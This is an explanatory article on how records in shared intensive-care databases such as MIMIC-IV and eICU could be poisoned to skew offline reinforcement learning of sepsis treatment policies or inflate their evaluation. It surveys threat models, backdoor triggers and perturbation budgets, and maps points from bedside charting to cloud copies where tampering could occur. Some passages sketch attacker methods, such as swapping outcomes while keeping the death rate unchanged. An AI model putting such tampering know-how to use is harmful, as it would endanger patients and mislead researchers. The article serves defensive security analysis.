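# Data tampering in shared patient datasets used for offline reinforcement learning

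## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why does medicine use shared patient data for it?

Offline reinforcement learning, or batch reinforcement learning, is a family of methods for learning a decision policy from a fixed set of past records, without new trials. In medicine, the records describe past patients, and the policy is a rule for choosing the next treatment and its amount from what staff currently know about a patient. Much of the work on intensive care uses a few databases shared by research groups around the world. Researchers also use the same kind of record to evaluate policies, because they cannot freely try untested ones on patients. Someone who could alter those records might therefore change which policy a research group learns, or make a bad policy look good.

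The usual test case is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. In septic shock, the blood vessels widen so far that blood pressure falls too low to supply the brain, heart and kidneys. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which narrow the vessels, and adjust both many times over several days. Sepsis affects more than 1.7 million adults a year in the United States and accounts for over a third of hospital deaths, according to *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026). In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) writes that sepsis is popular with researchers because its treatment is sequential, its outcomes are grave and large sets of records exist.

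### One intensive-care stay as a trajectory

The record of a hospital stay is a long, irregular list of measurements, doses and events, which researchers first have to divide into equal time steps. Sepsis studies have largely used one format, which *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes. It covers the 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and the 48 hours after it in four-hour windows, so each patient has at most 18 steps.

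The state summarizes the patient at one step. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), which includes a sepsis study of 16,912 stays, uses 20 values for the state, covering demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the treatment the staff gave during that step. Researchers commonly sort fluid volume and vasopressor dose into five bins each, so an action is one of 25 combinations. The reward is a number that scores the result. *The Mechanism Matters* gives a reward only at the end, +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies.

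Suppose a 67-year-old woman is in septic shock. In one window, her mean arterial pressure is 58 mm Hg and her blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, is 4 mmol/L. The staff give her a litre of fluid and a low dose of norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Four hours later, her pressure is 66 and her lactate is 3. The first readings, the treatment, the reward (zero so far) and the second readings form one transition. Her transitions, in order, form her trajectory, which ends with the reward of +15 or −15.

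To compare whole trajectories, an algorithm adds up the rewards into a return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 15 for survival at the end of 18 steps is worth 15 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 12.6, at the first step. With γ = 0.90 it is worth only 2.5, so an early decision gets little credit for saving a life two days later.

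A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The treatment habits of the clinicians in the records amount to a policy too, the behaviour policy, although no hospital writes it down and researchers have to estimate it from the data. The value of a policy in a state s is the average return of patients who start in s and receive treatment according to that policy from then on:

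V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s, π]

Many algorithms work with a finer quantity, Q(s, a), the expected return of giving treatment a in state s and choosing the best treatments afterwards. They go through the recorded transitions repeatedly and pull each estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

the reward at this step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The reward at the last step thus works its way back, pass by pass, to the decisions at the first. The learned policy then picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

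The maximum in that formula can lead to overestimates when the records are fixed. If only three patients in some state received a very high vasopressor dose, and all three happened to live, the algorithm can overrate the dose, and no new trial will correct the error. Conservative Q-Learning, the algorithm in *The Mechanism Matters*, counters this by lowering the estimated value of actions that the data do not support, but this also limits how far the policy departs from what clinicians already do. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) explains that imitating clinicians stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, while maximizing estimated value tends to favor treatments that the records cannot verify.

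### Why the same records train and test a policy

A program can learn a board game by losing a million times, but it can't learn to dose vasopressors by making that many mistakes on patients. Sepsis researchers treat this as settled. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) rules out online evaluation, meaning trials of the policy in live use, because it would require testing on living patients. The robotics part of the same work has no such limit, since a simulated robot can fall as many times as needed.

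Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy, called the evaluation policy, would do without trying it on patients. It uses data collected under another policy, in this case the clinicians'. Some estimators give more weight to patients who received the treatment the evaluation policy would have chosen. Others, such as fitted Q-evaluation, learn the evaluation policy's value from the recorded transitions.

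Either way, the answer is an estimate of something that never happened, and it depends on assumptions. In intensive care, the most fragile assumption is that the records contain everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the patients' outcomes. Zhao notes that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the record only partly captures. VentPilot, an offline reinforcement learning system for ventilator settings that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, illustrates the difficulty. Patients whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Seoul hospital and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. These figures are associations, as Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) stresses, because nobody had assigned those patients to VentPilot's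 guidance.

Researchers usually keep some patients out of training and evaluate the policy on them. This guards against a policy that fits quirks of its training data and fails on other patients. It is much less effective against altered records, because changes made before researchers split the database can appear in both the training and evaluation data.

Data poisoning means altering, adding or deleting training or evaluation data to change the result. It is deliberate, unlike the ordinary recording errors in intensive-care data. In the sepsis example, an attacker might change recorded deaths to survivals for patients who received a certain dose, so that the algorithm learns to prefer that dose. Or the attacker might alter a few evaluation records instead, so that a poor policy gets a high score. Most experiments on such attacks use simulators, robots or games. Applying their results to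 patient records is an inference that researchers have rarely checked on clinical data.

### The shared databases

Four collections of intensive-care records recur in this literature.

| Database | Origin | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | more than 40,000 patients |
| MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | the same hospital, 2008–2022 | 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 patients |
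| eICU Collaborative Research Database | 208 hospitals across the United States, 2014–2015 | 200,859 stays |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | one academic hospital in the Netherlands | 23,106 admissions of 20,109 patients |

MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. MIMIC-IV also covers the emergency department, which brings its total to 364,627 people. All four datasets contain what a treatment policy needs: vital signs, laboratory values, drugs and fluids with their times, and whether the patient survived.

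Researchers reuse shared patient datasets heavily, mainly because they can get access to them. Hospitals seldom share patient data, largely because of privacy. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) attributes the wide use of MIMIC-III to its permissive access scheme. A researcher who completes a course in human-subjects research and signs a data use agreement can work with MIMIC-IV without belonging to the hospital. Researchers also need large datasets. With 25 possible actions at each of 18 steps, a dataset must include many patients before any particular sequence of treatments appears more than once or twice.

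Researchers also reuse shared datasets partly out of habit, since the easiest way to compare a new algorithm with older ones is to use the same data and the same definitions of state and action. Some groups use more than one database. *medR* (2026) learns sepsis treatment from MIMIC-IV and the dosing of kidney replacement therapy from AmsterdamUMCdb. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes EZ-Vent, a ventilation system that drew on more than 26,000 ventilated cases from MIMIC and eICU.

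An altered table in one of these databases could therefore end up in many studies, though not equally in all of them, because each group selects its own patients. From MIMIC-IV, *The Mechanism Matters* selects 16,912 stays by diagnosis code, whereas *medR* applies clinical criteria, excludes patients with too many missing values and keeps 7,501 patients. One study may therefore include a tampered record that another excludes.

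### From the AI Clinician to OVISS

The first application of offline reinforcement learning to sepsis was the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It divided patients' conditions into a finite set of states and learned which of 25 fluid and vasopressor combinations to give in each, with death within 90 days as the outcome. Later groups mostly replaced these states with continuous measurements but kept much of the rest, including the four-hour time windows and the 25 treatment combinations.

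*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, is the most prominent recent study and departed from that template. It addressed the narrower question of when a patient already receiving norepinephrine should also get vasopressin, a second vasopressor. It used hourly steps, up to 120 hours, and the only choice at each step was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined hospital death with changes in lactate, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and an organ failure score, and the discount factor was 0.99.

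They derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, using the data warehouse of the University of California, San Francisco. They then evaluated it on another 628 patients from the same source and on 10,217 external patients (3,056 in MIMIC-IV, 910 in eICU and 6,251 from the University of Pittsburgh's hospitals). Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of the external patients. Under the rule, 87% would have received it, and it would have been started at a lower norepinephrine dose (median 0.20 versus 0.37 µg/kg/min).

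Weighted importance sampling, an estimator that gives more weight to patients whose treatment fits the new policy, estimated the rule's reward to be 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate regression, patients whose care agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91).

An attacker who altered MIMIC-IV and eICU could have changed how well the rule appeared to perform, because those two databases supplied 3,966 of the 10,217 external patients. The rule itself would not have changed, because it came from the Californian data.

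The mortality result also depends on modelling choices. When Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval that included no effect. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights on the parts of the reward, the result was no longer statistically significant. An association this sensitive to modelling choices may also be sensitive to altered records, though the study did not test that.

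Sepsis research in 2026 follows the older template with different algorithms. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* presents R-LLMC, in which a language model trained on clinicians' decisions assigns probabilities to the 25 actions. A second component, trained on outcomes, chooses among the likely actions by their estimated long-term value. The system writes its explanation after the selection, so the explanation cannot influence the treatment. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* applies a method from simulated robotics to MIMIC-III, and its reported results include how often its policy agrees with the clinicians.

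### Has anyone tested these policies on patients?

Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their rule on new patients under a plan fixed beforehand, and they call for randomised trials before any bedside use. VASSPR, a trial on a closely related question, has since reported results. It compared recommendations to start vasopressin early or late in 3,959 adults with septic shock at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026). Survival after 28 days and the other measures of recovery were similar in both groups. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no advantage from starting earlier.

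VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule. The trial began in February 2024, a year before OVISS appeared, and its early strategy used a fixed dose threshold, whereas the OVISS rule weighs many features of the patient hour by hour. A defender of the rule could add that three simple thresholds for starting vasopressin did worse than the clinicians in the OVISS data. Still, if starting vasopressin earlier and in far more patients lowered mortality by as much as the odds ratio of 0.81 suggests, a trial of nearly 4,000 people would probably have shown some sign of it. The trial makes it less likely that the association is causal, but does not rule it out.

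Zhao's September 2026 review of the field, which covers work through 2025, finds that most studies are retrospective, prospective evaluations are scarce, and most reported progress remains far from routine care. Prospective evidence is more common where the stakes of a single decision are low. For example, studies of phone messages that encourage people to exercise or take their medication randomise participants more often. Other kinds of AI have also been slow to enter intensive care. Of 1,263 studies that reviewers sorted by maturity in 2025, 25 had reached clinical integration.

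A learned policy can affect treatment even before any hospital installs it. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presented the OVISS study to practising doctors as a sign that they could improve survival by starting vasopressin earlier and more often. In the same article, Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at such decisions. A finding based on altered records could reach doctors in the same way.

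## What is the attacker assumed to know, to want and to be able to change?

Whether data poisoning works, or a defence stops it, depends on what researchers assume about the attacker. These assumptions make up the threat model, which covers what the attacker knows and wants, which parts of the data they can alter, and by how much. Threat models for offline reinforcement learning differ so widely that a result under one may not hold under another. None of the seven main works compared here used real patient records. One simulated cancer and HIV patients, and the others used robots, driving, games or small artificial problems.

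### Reading the data, knowing the analysis, writing to the data

Tampering with a shared dataset requires write access, meaning some way to alter, add or delete records that other people will use. Any researcher who meets the access conditions can read MIMIC-IV, and if a research group publishes its code, a reader also knows how that group builds its states and rewards. But reading the data and code doesn't let anyone change a value in the copy that other researchers download. Someone who edits their own copy spoils only their own work and that of anyone they pass it to.

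In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists control of the training data as a capability and treats the attacker's knowledge separately. Being able to read the data still helps an attacker, because it shows which changes would do the most damage.

Write access can include the ability to have data deleted, which also changes what the policy learns from. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a legitimate contributor who adds trajectories to a shared dataset and later asks the provider to delete some of them. The attack is possible only if the provider lets contributors withdraw selected batches.

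*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) counts anyone who can alter and publish a dataset as a possible attacker, and notes that almost anyone can contribute to open-source collections. This assumption is reasonable for simulated robot data, which anyone with a computer can produce. It fits a hospital database less well, because the records come from patient care and far fewer people can write to them.

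### What the attacker knows

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a grey-box attacker is in between. NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong and says researchers use it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) assumes nearly the most knowledgeable attacker possible. The attacker has the original data and knows the learning algorithm, including which model of the environment it will pick if several fit the data equally well.

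In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) assume a white-box attacker who targets evaluation. The attacker has the data, the evaluation policy and the discount factor, and knows how the researchers estimate the behaviour policy and the values. They call this setting commonplace in healthcare, where developers often publish models so that others can vet them. This argument covers only what the attacker knows. The ability to change the data is a separate assumption, since public vetting does not by itself provide it.

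Other papers assume an attacker who does not know which algorithm the victim uses. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024), the attacker also cannot observe training, but needs the whole dataset. *CS-GBA* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Both papers call their attacker black-box, although someone who has read every training record would count as grey-box under NIST's definitions. The label is therefore a poor guide to how hard the attack would be on MIMIC-IV, where reading the data is the easiest step.

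*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) also considers an attacker with access to only part of the data, as little as 1% in some tests. A medical counterpart might be someone at one of the 208 hospitals in eICU, each of which contributed about 0.5% of the stays on average. Their experiments used simulated robots and driving, so the comparison applies to the attacker's access, not to the likely damage.

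### What the attacker wants

Ma and colleagues' attacker wants the algorithm to learn one specific policy. In sepsis, that might be a policy of giving every patient vasopressin. The attackers in the papers by Xu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues just want the learned policy to perform badly, in whatever way is easiest.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a policy learns from poisoned data. It changes the policy's behaviour only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. The attacker in Gong and colleagues' work wants the policy to act normally without the trigger and as badly as possible with it. In *CS-GBA*, the attacker chooses the specific action the trigger should produce, which in medicine could be a particular dose. NIST notes that backdoors, unlike other attacks, require control of data both in training and in use. Gong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a small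 sign beside a road to trigger a self-driving car. In a hospital, the attacker would have to enter a false reading for a patient or choose a trigger that some patients would show anyway.

Lobo and colleagues' attacker falsifies a policy's estimated value without changing the policy itself. A hospital might then approve a bad policy because its estimate is too high, or reject a good one because its estimate is too low. This matters particularly in medicine, where nobody can simply try the policy out to discover the error.

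Two of the seven works, *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), study defences. They compute certificates, which are proved bounds on how much a stated amount of poisoning can affect a policy. A certificate covers every dataset that this amount of poisoning could produce, so it holds whatever the attacker knows or wants.

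### What the attacker alters, and when

Both Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues let the attacker change only rewards. Xu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that rewards often come from outside, such as from human users, while the learner determines the states. This reasoning does not carry over well to sepsis, because researchers calculate the reward from the patient's record. If the reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, an attacker who can write only to the database has to change the record of whether the patient lived. With the OVISS reward, which includes lactate and blood pressure, one false lactate value would change both the state and the reward.

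Lobo and colleagues' method can alter states or rewards, but their experiments alter only states. The altered states are numerical features that a neural network has computed from the simulated patient's condition. Someone attacking a hospital database would have to find laboratory values that produce the desired features, a step the experiments do not include. Zhou and colleagues' attacker alters states and actions, and Gong and colleagues' attacker alters states, actions and rewards.

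It also matters whether the attacker changes the data during collection, which Liu and colleagues call trajectory-level poisoning, or afterwards, which they call transition-level poisoning. For example, the mean arterial pressure of the 67-year-old woman in septic shock rose from 58 to 66 mm Hg after treatment. If someone changes the 66 to 56 in the finished database, her other readings and treatments stay as they were, and the false value may look odd beside them.

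Now suppose the monitor shows 56 while she is in intensive care. The staff may raise her norepinephrine in response, and her body responds to the higher dose. Every later entry is then accurate, but it records a course of events that the false reading caused. Because one alteration can affect the rest of the trajectory, Liu and colleagues count changed trajectories in this case. Such an attack could also harm the patient directly, before anyone trains a policy on her record.

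In practice, the unit of data an attacker changes need not depend on when the tampering happens. Someone with write access to a finished database could replace a whole stay with an invented one. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can do this, replacing any trajectory with an arbitrary one.

### How much the attacker may change

Lobo and colleagues give the budget in its most common form. Let n be the number of transitions in the dataset D, δᵢ the change to transition i, and v the estimated value of the policy. The attacker tries to

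maximize v(D + δ) − v(D),

subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i, with at most αn of the δᵢ different from zero.

The attacker may alter at most a fraction α of the records and change each one by at most ε. To lower the estimate instead of raising it, the attacker reverses the sign of the first line.

| Work | What the attacker knows | Goal | What the attacker alters | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | data and algorithm | a chosen policy | rewards | no cap, but the attacker keeps the total change as small as possible |
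| Lobo and colleagues | data, evaluation policy and estimation methods | a false value estimate | states or rewards | α of transitions, ε for each |
| Xu and colleagues | all the data, not the algorithm | a poor policy | rewards | ε for each reward and a cap on the total change |
| Gong and colleagues (BAFFLE) | data, not the algorithm | a backdoor | states, actions and rewards | α, mainly 10% |
| Zhou and colleagues | all or part of the data | a poor policy | states and actions | α, mainly 1% or 5%, and ε, mainly 5% |
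| Wu and colleagues (COPA) | no limit | any | whole trajectories | a number of trajectories, no ε |
| Liu and colleagues | no limit | any | trajectories or transitions | a number of changes, no ε |

The limit on ε is a proxy for how hard the tampering is to notice. Lobo and colleagues include it to keep the altered transitions from standing out as anomalies. Xu and colleagues reason that one extreme reward would look suspicious, and that too many slightly wrong ones would make the whole dataset look unreliable, so they also cap the total. These are sensible guesses, but none of the budgets is based on a test of what a clinician or data manager would notice.

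A small ε can also permit large changes. Lobo and colleagues measure ε against σ, roughly the typical distance between two states in the dataset. Some of their main results use ε = 0.5σ, which lets the attacker move a record by up to half that distance. Under their distance measure, the attacker does best by putting the whole change into a single feature.

Zhou and colleagues limit each change to 5% of the largest value in the state. If a patient's state were a pressure of 58 and a lactate of 4, either number could change by up to 2.9, enough to bring the lactate down to a normal 1.1. Putting the measurements on a common scale first would avoid this, but the meaning of ε would then depend on the scale.

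A large change to a reward may go unnoticed. Changing a recorded death to a survival moves the reward by 30 points, the maximum, yet the record looks like any other survivor's. Xu and colleagues' main experiments allow changes of that relative size, since they cap the change to each reward at twice the largest reward in the data.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also object to setting the same limit on changes to every record, because records differ in their temporal-difference error, the gap between the current estimate Q(s, a) and the target the algorithm moves it towards. They approximate the damage as the sum of each record's error times the size of its change, and cap only the sum of the squared changes. The most damaging attack then changes each record in proportion to its error.

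Suppose three records have errors of 1, 1 and 10, and the cap is 102. Equal changes of about 5.8 each give a damage score of 70, while changes of 1, 1 and 10 give 102. Qiu and colleagues argue that concentrating the changes also makes them harder to detect, but their main simulated-robot experiments measure damage to the policy rather than detection.

### The budgets in patients

A sepsis cohort of about 20,000 stays is realistic. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) lists two studies of treatment dosing that used 19,633 and 20,927 cases from MIMIC-III. In a cohort of 20,000, 1% is 200 stays, 5% is 1,000 and 10% is 2,000.

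In most of the attacks, however, α is a fraction of transitions. At 18 steps per stay, the cohort has up to 360,000 transitions, and 1% is 3,600. An attacker could alter every step in 200 stays or one step in each of 3,600 stays. The same α can therefore involve 18 times as many patients, which matters if the attacker has to open each record separately.

Papers also differ in how they count changed trajectories. Wu and colleagues count a replacement as two changes, one removal and one addition, so replacing 200 stays uses up a budget of 400. Liu and colleagues would count the same replacements as 200 changes.

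An attack budget that seems moderate for a simulated robot can be easy to notice in hospital data. Xu and colleagues set the total budget at the amount needed to invert 30% of the rewards. In this cohort, where each patient's only reward comes at the end, that would mean swapping the outcomes of 6,000 patients. If 15% of the patients had died, swapping outcomes at random would raise the recorded death rate to 36%, which anyone who calculated the rate would notice. To keep it at 15%, the attacker would have to record all 3,000 patients who died as survivors and 3,000 survivors as dead.

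A percentage may not be the right measure. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples, typically 100 to 500, rather than their share of the data. The 200 stays would fall within that range. But their evidence comes largely from image and language models, and whether the same holds for treatment policies is an open question.

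### Who might have a motive?

Abtahi and colleagues consider insiders whose jobs let them write to clinical data, such as technicians, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators. They propose five motives: harming particular patients, sabotaging an institution, undermining a rival health system, acting on an ideology, and manipulating clinical or financial outcomes for personal gain. They describe their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents.

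Money is the most plausible motive, but it fits data poisoning less well than fraud against a finished model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), discussing 2019 work by Finlayson and colleagues, gives the example of a fraudulent insurance claim that a model wrongly scores as low-risk. The fraudster changes the model's input and gets paid soon afterwards. Someone who poisons a shared research database might wait years and never benefit, because each research group selects its own patients and few learned policies are used in patient care.

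This paragraph is conjecture. A company seeking approval for its own treatment software would have the clearest reason to want a false value estimate, and a drug maker might want a policy that favours its product. Either would do better to alter the data behind one decisive study than to alter MIMIC-IV and hope that a useful study draws on it. A researcher who wanted an impressive result could edit their own copy of the data, which is ordinary research fraud and needs no write access to the shared database. A saboteur would care less about which study went wrong, so a widely used database would suit them better. The people best placed to alter records at the source, such as documentation staff, have no obvious stake in any particular treatment policy, so an outsider with a motive would probably have to recruit one of them or steal their access.

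## Where between the bedside and the researcher could records be altered?

A blood pressure reading used to train a treatment policy can pass through seven places where someone could change it. These places differ in who can write to the data, what trace a change leaves, and how many later studies would use the changed data. MIMIC-IV is a useful example because its makers publish how they build it and what went wrong in past releases. The table's entries for hospital systems and private copies are inferences from how such systems usually work.

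| Place | Who can write | Trace of a change | Who inherits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside entry | staff who document care | hospital logs, and a coded user number in MIMIC-IV | every study that includes the patient |
| Hospital record system | hospital data and computing staff | hospital logs | every later extraction |
| Extraction and de-identification | the team preparing the release | the team's own code and logs | all users of the release |
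| Official repository | its maintainers | version numbers and release notes | everyone who downloads that version |
| Cloud copy | maintainers and cloud administrators | announcements and cloud logs | everyone who queries it, at once |
| Derived cohort or benchmark | its authors | public code history, or none | everyone who builds on it |
| Analyst's own copy | the analyst | usually none that others can see | readers of that analyst's work |

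### At the bedside

If the 67-year-old woman in septic shock were a patient at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, her nurse would chart her blood pressure of 58 mm Hg in MetaVision, the hospital's intensive care software. Her lactate of 4 would go into a separate hospital-wide record system. MIMIC-IV draws on both systems. A false entry in one would not change the other, so the two may then contradict each other.

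Each charted event in the intensive-care tables has a coded number for the user who documented it, who may not be the person who carried it out. Johnson and colleagues added these codes in January 2023, with version 2.2. An outside researcher cannot turn a code into a name, but can check whether odd values cluster under one code. These codes are probably the best trace of bedside tampering that reaches the public, although an entry made with a borrowed login would carry the wrong person's code.

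Abtahi and colleagues consider insiders ranging from radiology and pathology staff to data analysts. In their threat model, these insiders can change only the data that their job covers. They cannot tamper with the model's code, the computers that train it or the system in which a hospital later runs it.

A radiology technician could do little to influence a sepsis policy, because scans are not usually part of its state. Documentation staff could do more, since they handle the vital signs and doses the policy learns from. An analyst with write access to stored records could do even more by altering many patients' records at once.

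Abtahi and colleagues argue that routine access is often enough for an attack, and that health data come from hundreds of collection points, any of which an attacker could use. But someone working at the bedside would find it hard to alter enough records. Even 1% of a 20,000-stay cohort is 200 stays. A nurse who looks after one or two patients a shift would need many months to reach that many people with sepsis, and would leave the same user code on the entries. The nurse would then have to wait for the data to be released, since records of patients treated in 2020 reached MIMIC-IV only in July 2024. No one knows whether 200 altered stays would change a sepsis policy, because most experiments on altered records used simulators, robots or games.

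Abtahi and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that needs no one employed at the hospital. Between 200 and 500 paid recruits would book appointments over 12 to 18 months and give false medical histories, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. They rate their confidence in this scenario as low and know of no precedent. It suits outpatient records far better than intensive care records, which include measurements that recruits cannot fake, such as a high lactate level.

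### Extraction and de-identification

Johnson and colleagues built MIMIC-IV in three steps. First, they listed every patient admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit and extracted those patients' rows from the two hospital systems. Next, they reorganised the rows into fewer, simpler tables. Finally, they removed identifying details, replaced patient numbers with random ones and moved each patient's dates into the future by a random number of days.

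The reorganisation is meant to make the data easier to analyse, and it removes the audit trails, which are the logs of who changed an entry and when. Most researchers would never open such a log, but without it, someone who finds a pressure of 56 cannot tell whether this was the first value entered or a later correction. Corrections are common in hospitals and nearly always honest. The procedures table once had columns for who had edited or cancelled a comment and when. Johnson and colleagues dropped these columns in version 2.0 because they were empty, so this removed no data.

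The date shifts also hide whether suspicious records from different patients cluster in time. A four-hour gap within one patient's record is still four hours, but dates no longer line up between patients, and an outside user can place a stay only within a band of about three years. If someone had falsified records during a single week in 2019, the hospital could look for a cluster in that week, but a researcher elsewhere could not. The shared data keep the user codes and, because the offsets are in days, the times of day.

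Johnson and colleagues also chose not to clean the data, so that it would reflect real clinical records, and they tell users to expect implausible values. This is a sound decision for research, because cleaning would build one team's judgement into everyone's data and might delete genuine extremes from the sickest patients. But it also lets users easily explain an odd value without suspecting tampering, and each research group applies its own rules for what to discard.

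Whether the patient died is the most important entry for most sepsis policies. MIMIC-IV takes dates of death from hospital and state records, matching the state records by name, date of birth and social security number. If both sources have a date, it uses the hospital's. The released column holds only one date, so researchers cannot see where the two sources disagreed.

Legitimate changes at this stage can be large. When version 2.0 added state death records in June 2022, the number of intensive-care patients with a date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. A study that used death within 90 days as its outcome, as the AI Clinician did, could have calculated quite different rewards for the same patients from versions 1.0 and 2.0.

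A malicious change made while the dataset is being prepared for release would reach every user. The evidence would be in the hospital's original data and the preparation team's code and logs, which outside users do not normally see. No other stage combines such wide reach with so little visible evidence. The main protection is that few people work on preparation.

### The official repository and its cloud copies

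The finished tables go to PhysioNet, a repository of medical data that began in 1999 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. By June 2025 it had 215 openly available databases and more than 150 that require credentials, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models* (Clifford, 2026). MIMIC-IV requires credentials, and users who have them can read the data but not change it. Users report the errors they find, and the maintainers decide what to change in the next version.

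The maintainers make mistakes too. In version 3.0, released on July 23, 2024, they unintentionally changed the item codes for some laboratory tests from those in version 2.2. Researchers' programs use these numeric codes to identify which test a result belongs to. If lactate had been among the affected tests, a program written for version 2.2 might have found no lactate values, or values from another test. Users reported the error, and the team restored the old codes in version 3.1 on October 11, 80 days after the faulty release. The same update removed two patients who appeared in other data tables but not in the master patient table.

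Users had caught errors before. An early version counted some transfers to ordinary wards as intensive-care stays and left out some stays that should have been counted. Two users reported the problem, and the team regenerated the identifiers of all intensive-care stays for version 1.0. Another user found errors in the standard codes that label laboratory tests. Clifford says teams in PhysioNet's annual competitions also find errors in the data as they work on a problem for six months or more.

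None of these episodes was an attack. They suggest that the repository is open to correction, but they are weak evidence that users would notice tampering. Most of the reported faults were structural, such as a broken link between tables, values in the wrong column or patients assigned to the wrong unit. Users tend to find such faults when a program returns nonsense. A false but plausible lactate value, in the right column and under the right code, would not cause that kind of error.

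Many researchers query MIMIC-IV on BigQuery, Google's cloud database service, instead of downloading it. On November 12, 2024, the MIMIC-IV team announced that version 3.1 was available there under names that included the version number. Copies under names without a version number still contained version 2.2, and the team said it would replace their contents with version 3.1 on November 25.

This was also routine maintenance. The team gave 13 days' warning, and anyone who wanted to stay with version 2.2 could use the name that specified it. But a researcher who missed the notice could have run the same saved query, with the same dataset name, before and after the switch and received no error message. The first run would have drawn on 73,181 intensive-care stays and the second on 94,458, or 29% more. Someone with the maintainers' write access could make a much smaller change in the same way.

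Older methods of distribution could make later tampering easier to detect. Clifford recounts that by the end of the 1990s, PhysioNet's founders had mailed about 400 CD-ROMs of their heart-rhythm recordings to researchers around the world. Nobody in Boston could alter a disc in another laboratory, so every old disc could serve as a check on later copies. A downloaded version of MIMIC-IV can do the same if the researcher keeps it, but a researcher who queries the data in the cloud receives only the results and has no copy of the records to compare.

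### Derived cohorts, benchmarks and private copies

Few sepsis researchers work directly from the released tables. Most use cohorts, definitions or code that someone else has prepared, and different people can change each of these. The MIMIC Code Repository is an open collection of code for working with the database. After errors were found in the laboratory codes, Johnson and colleagues removed the column containing them from the release and moved its development to this repository, where outside users can contribute. Changes to shared code can alter a cohort without changing any value in the database, although a public code repository normally records who made each change and when.

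PhysioNet asks researchers who derive new datasets from MIMIC to share them on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the source and to name the parent database, which preserves a documented link to the original. Some derived resources are shared outside that system for good reasons. *ICU-Sepsis*, by Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, turns the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III into a small simulated environment for testing reinforcement learning algorithms. The environment has 716 patient states, the usual 25 treatments, and a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. Because the files contain only summary statistics, anyone can download them from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and use or modify them without taking a course or signing an agreement.

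A false record in MIMIC-III would have only a limited effect on this benchmark. Choudhary and colleagues estimate a treatment's effects in a given state only if the data contain about 20 examples of it, a threshold they raised from five. With 20 examples, one altered transition can shift an estimated probability by about 5 percentage points, and with more examples the shift is smaller. But a change to the finished table could be any size and would reach everyone who downloaded that copy.

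Someone with access to MIMIC-III could check a copy of the table for changes by rebuilding it and comparing the two, because Choudhary and colleagues fixed the random seed and describe how they made the table. They state that the environment should not guide medical practice. A corrupted copy would therefore be more likely to mislead researchers about which algorithm works best than to change a patient's treatment directly.

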